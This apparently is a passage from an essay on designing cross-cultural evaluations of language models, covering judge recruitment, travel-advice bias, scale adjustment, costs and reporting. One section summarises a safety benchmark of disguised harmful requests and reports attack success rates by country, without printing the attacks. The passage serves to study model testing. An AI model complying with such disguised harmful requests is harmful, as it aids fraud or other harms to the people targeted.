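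A few judges can still catch factual errors about a country's customs. Any two adults from Cairo can tell that a holiday falls in the wrong month or that nobody in Egypt has heard of a supposed custom. They are less reliable at judging how much a custom matters. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the two annotators for each country agreed on more than nine in ten yes-or-no checks, but only moderately (0.50 on a chance-corrected scale) on how strongly people would react to a violation.

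ArabPref mostly had its judges check norms taken from travel sources. They could reject a norm but could not add one that the sources missed. Its reference population is in effect the people who write travel advice, subject to a veto by two or three residents. It would be better to have a few residents write and check the items and a much larger sample answer them.

### Travel advice and stereotypes

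Travel advice is meant to keep foreigners out of trouble, so it is biased towards the most cautious behaviour that anyone might expect. For example, ArabPref's preferred behaviour for alcohol in Algeria is to avoid possessing any, although Algeria produces wine and sells it legally. An Algerian reviewer would have little reason to call this advice wrong, since nobody gets into trouble by following it. But advice for a careful visitor does not show what Algerians think of a neighbour who drinks. A model trained on such items would be stricter with Algerians than many Algerians are with each other.

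A test that contains stereotypes also rewards a model for repeating them. In BLEnD, evaluators classed 48% of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia as stereotypical. The model also kept naming one famous dish, *seblak*, in response to different questions about food in West Java. Comparison with residents' answers exposed these mistakes, but a test that took its answers from guidebooks might well have marked some of them correct.

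Recording the country solves only half of the problem that Keleg sees in tests of a single "Arab culture", because researchers still have to check whether a custom is widely shared within the country. Travel advice is a reasonable source of topics, but the answers should come from residents, who are asked what they themselves would think of a person who behaved in the way described.

### Whether the answers are comparable

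Two countries' averages can differ because people understand the question or use the scale differently. It helps when countries share a language, since they can use the same questionnaire, but identical wording does not always mean the same thing. In Spain, *coger el autobús* is the normal way to say "take the bus". In Mexico and Argentina, *coger* is a vulgar word for having sex, which would distort ratings of a question about whether someone should *coger* a seat on the bus. The questionnaire therefore needs small local changes, and residents should restate each question in their own words to confirm that its meaning is the same.

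Differences in how people use a scale are harder to detect. If Mexicans choose higher numbers than Spaniards whatever the question, they will look more tolerant of everything. Researchers can subtract each country's average over all questions:

adjusted rating = country's rating for the item − country's average rating over all items

The adjusted ratings show which behaviours people in a country consider relatively worse, regardless of how they tend to use the rating scale. But a country whose people really are stricter about everything will no longer look strict. Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted ratings lets readers see which conclusions depend on the adjustment. Asking people to choose between two concrete behaviours avoids the problem, but it doesn't measure how acceptable either one is.

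None of this makes scores comparable when each country has different questions. A test that needs local items, as safety tests often do, should also include a common set for all countries and base comparisons between countries on that set.

### Countries that disagree with themselves

Scoring countries separately does not remove disagreement within each country. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators per country judge whether texts were safe. Some Thais considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. The researchers labeled items without a clear majority "sensitive", which preserves the disagreement in the data. The main results don't show it, because the filters they tested could output only "safe" or "harmful", and the researchers counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful.

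Evaluations can sometimes score units smaller than a country. BLEnD scores West Java separately from Indonesia and includes Assam and northern Nigeria as separate regions. Residents of West Java and Indonesia gave more similar answers than almost any other pair, so separating them added little. In ArabPref, the Tunisian norm on holding hands in public applies to married couples in cities, which suggests that the question might need two answers for Tunisia.

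An evaluation can't subdivide countries indefinitely, and pluriareal critics of national standards would point out that the important boundary may not follow any border. The sensible course is to record each judge's region, age, religion and first language, publish the full distribution of answers, and split a country where the answers show a large and stable difference.

### What the extra countries cost

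There are about twenty Spanish-speaking countries, so a test with 100 judges in each would need about 2,000 people. That is a lot for a university group, but *D3CODE*, the study of offensive English comments, recruited more than twice as many.

Most of the expense is for people's work. Asking a model 16,000 short questions is cheap, and the human answers can be reused for every later model until norms change. For the crossed design with three countries, paying 300 people $30 each for an hour's work would cost $9,000, plus fees and the time of those who write the questions. If each person rated 40 of the 200 questions, every question would get 20 ratings per country. That is little evidence about any one question but enough to show patterns across all of them.

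A developer who cannot afford to evaluate every country can begin with a few whose norms are likely to differ, and state which countries are missing. For example, a Spanish-language evaluation that covers Spain, Mexico and Argentina still omits Central America, the Andean countries and Equatorial Guinea. Commercial developers have the least reason to pay for evaluations in small states, so public money would do the most good there.

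### When one standard should apply everywhere

An evaluation can score countries separately and still hold models to the same standard in each. A model should refuse to help steal a tenant's deposit in any country, whatever a survey there might find. The other half of *XL-SafetyBench* applies a common standard in this way. It contains 450 disguised harmful requests per country, half about kinds of harm that are the same everywhere and half about local ones. A Korean example concerns *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate for shared harms (44.2%) and local ones (45.3%), although the requests about shared harms also mention local banks and apps.

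An evaluation that applies the same standard to every country should still report results by country, because models may not meet the standard equally well in each. American attacks succeeded against GPT-5-mini 37% of the time, and Emirati attacks 85% of the time. The attacks differ between countries, so some of this gap may come from their difficulty, but reporting only the average of 59% would have hidden the gap.

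The limits of the common standard are harder to set. Pistilli and colleagues tied their labels to human-rights documents such as the Universal Declaration. Unlike a survey-based target, this protects minorities from a hostile national majority. But someone has to choose the documents. For gay and transgender rights, they include the Yogyakarta Principles, a document written by a group of experts rather than a treaty. The five researchers who applied the labels were all white and lived in the United States, Britain or the European Union. A broad common standard can therefore reintroduce one region's norms as if they were universal.

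A common baseline is easier to defend if it covers only serious harms that almost every country's law forbids, such as fraud, trafficking and violence, and leaves manners, dress and hospitality to local judgment. On subjects that fall between the two, such as blasphemy and homosexuality, a model can describe a norm without endorsing it. For example, it can warn a traveller that a country punishes insults to its king without approving of the law, and the cultural half of the test gives credit for such warnings. Test-makers should decide whether each item falls under the common baseline or the local standard before they see any results.

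The two kinds of item also need separate scores. Among the study's seven closed-weight models, resistance to attacks had no clear relation to cultural awareness (the correlation between attack success and awareness was −0.27, which could easily be due to chance). Grok 4.20 resisted about 70% of attacks but noticed only 25% of the cultural mistakes.

### What a report should state

Someone who reads a score for Spanish or Arabic should be able to find the following next to it:

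- The countries that supplied the items, the judges and the target, listed separately, since they often differ.
- How the researchers recruited the judges in each country, how many there were, and their age, education, region and first language.
- The national variety of the prompts, and whether the prompts named a country.
- Which items have a common standard and which a local one.
- The weight of each country in any average.
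- The score for each country, with its margin of error and the number of refusals.
- The gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

The results of Xu and colleagues show what the last two items add. They trained their model on its own answers about different cultures. Across the nine countries where English is the main or an official language, the average score, with each country weighted equally, rose from 66.9 to 68.4 under one version of the training. That average does not show that Nigeria gained 5 points and Australia nothing, or that the gap between Canada and Kenya narrowed from 13.1 to 11.0.

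The gap needs careful reading because it grows with the number of countries even when a model serves all of them equally well. With more countries, it becomes likelier that one will get an unlucky set of questions and another a lucky one. For a model that answers half of all questions correctly, chance alone would produce these gaps on average, in percentage points:

| Number of countries | 100 questions per country | 500 questions per country |
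|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 20 | 19 | 8 |

Similar questions increase the gap between countries that chance alone would produce. The 100 cultural scenarios per country in *XL-SafetyBench* come from 20 customs. If a model tends to detect a custom in all five of its scenarios or in none, the 100 scenarios carry little more information than 20 questions would, and the expected chance gap between ten countries rises from 15 points towards 34. GPT-5.4's measured gap, between the United States and Turkey, is 33 points. AraDICE-Culture, one of the Arabic tests that Keleg lists, has 30 questions for each of six countries, which implies a chance gap of about 23 points. A report should print the gap expected from chance beside the measured gap, so that readers don't treat a chance difference on a short test as evidence that the model is unfair.
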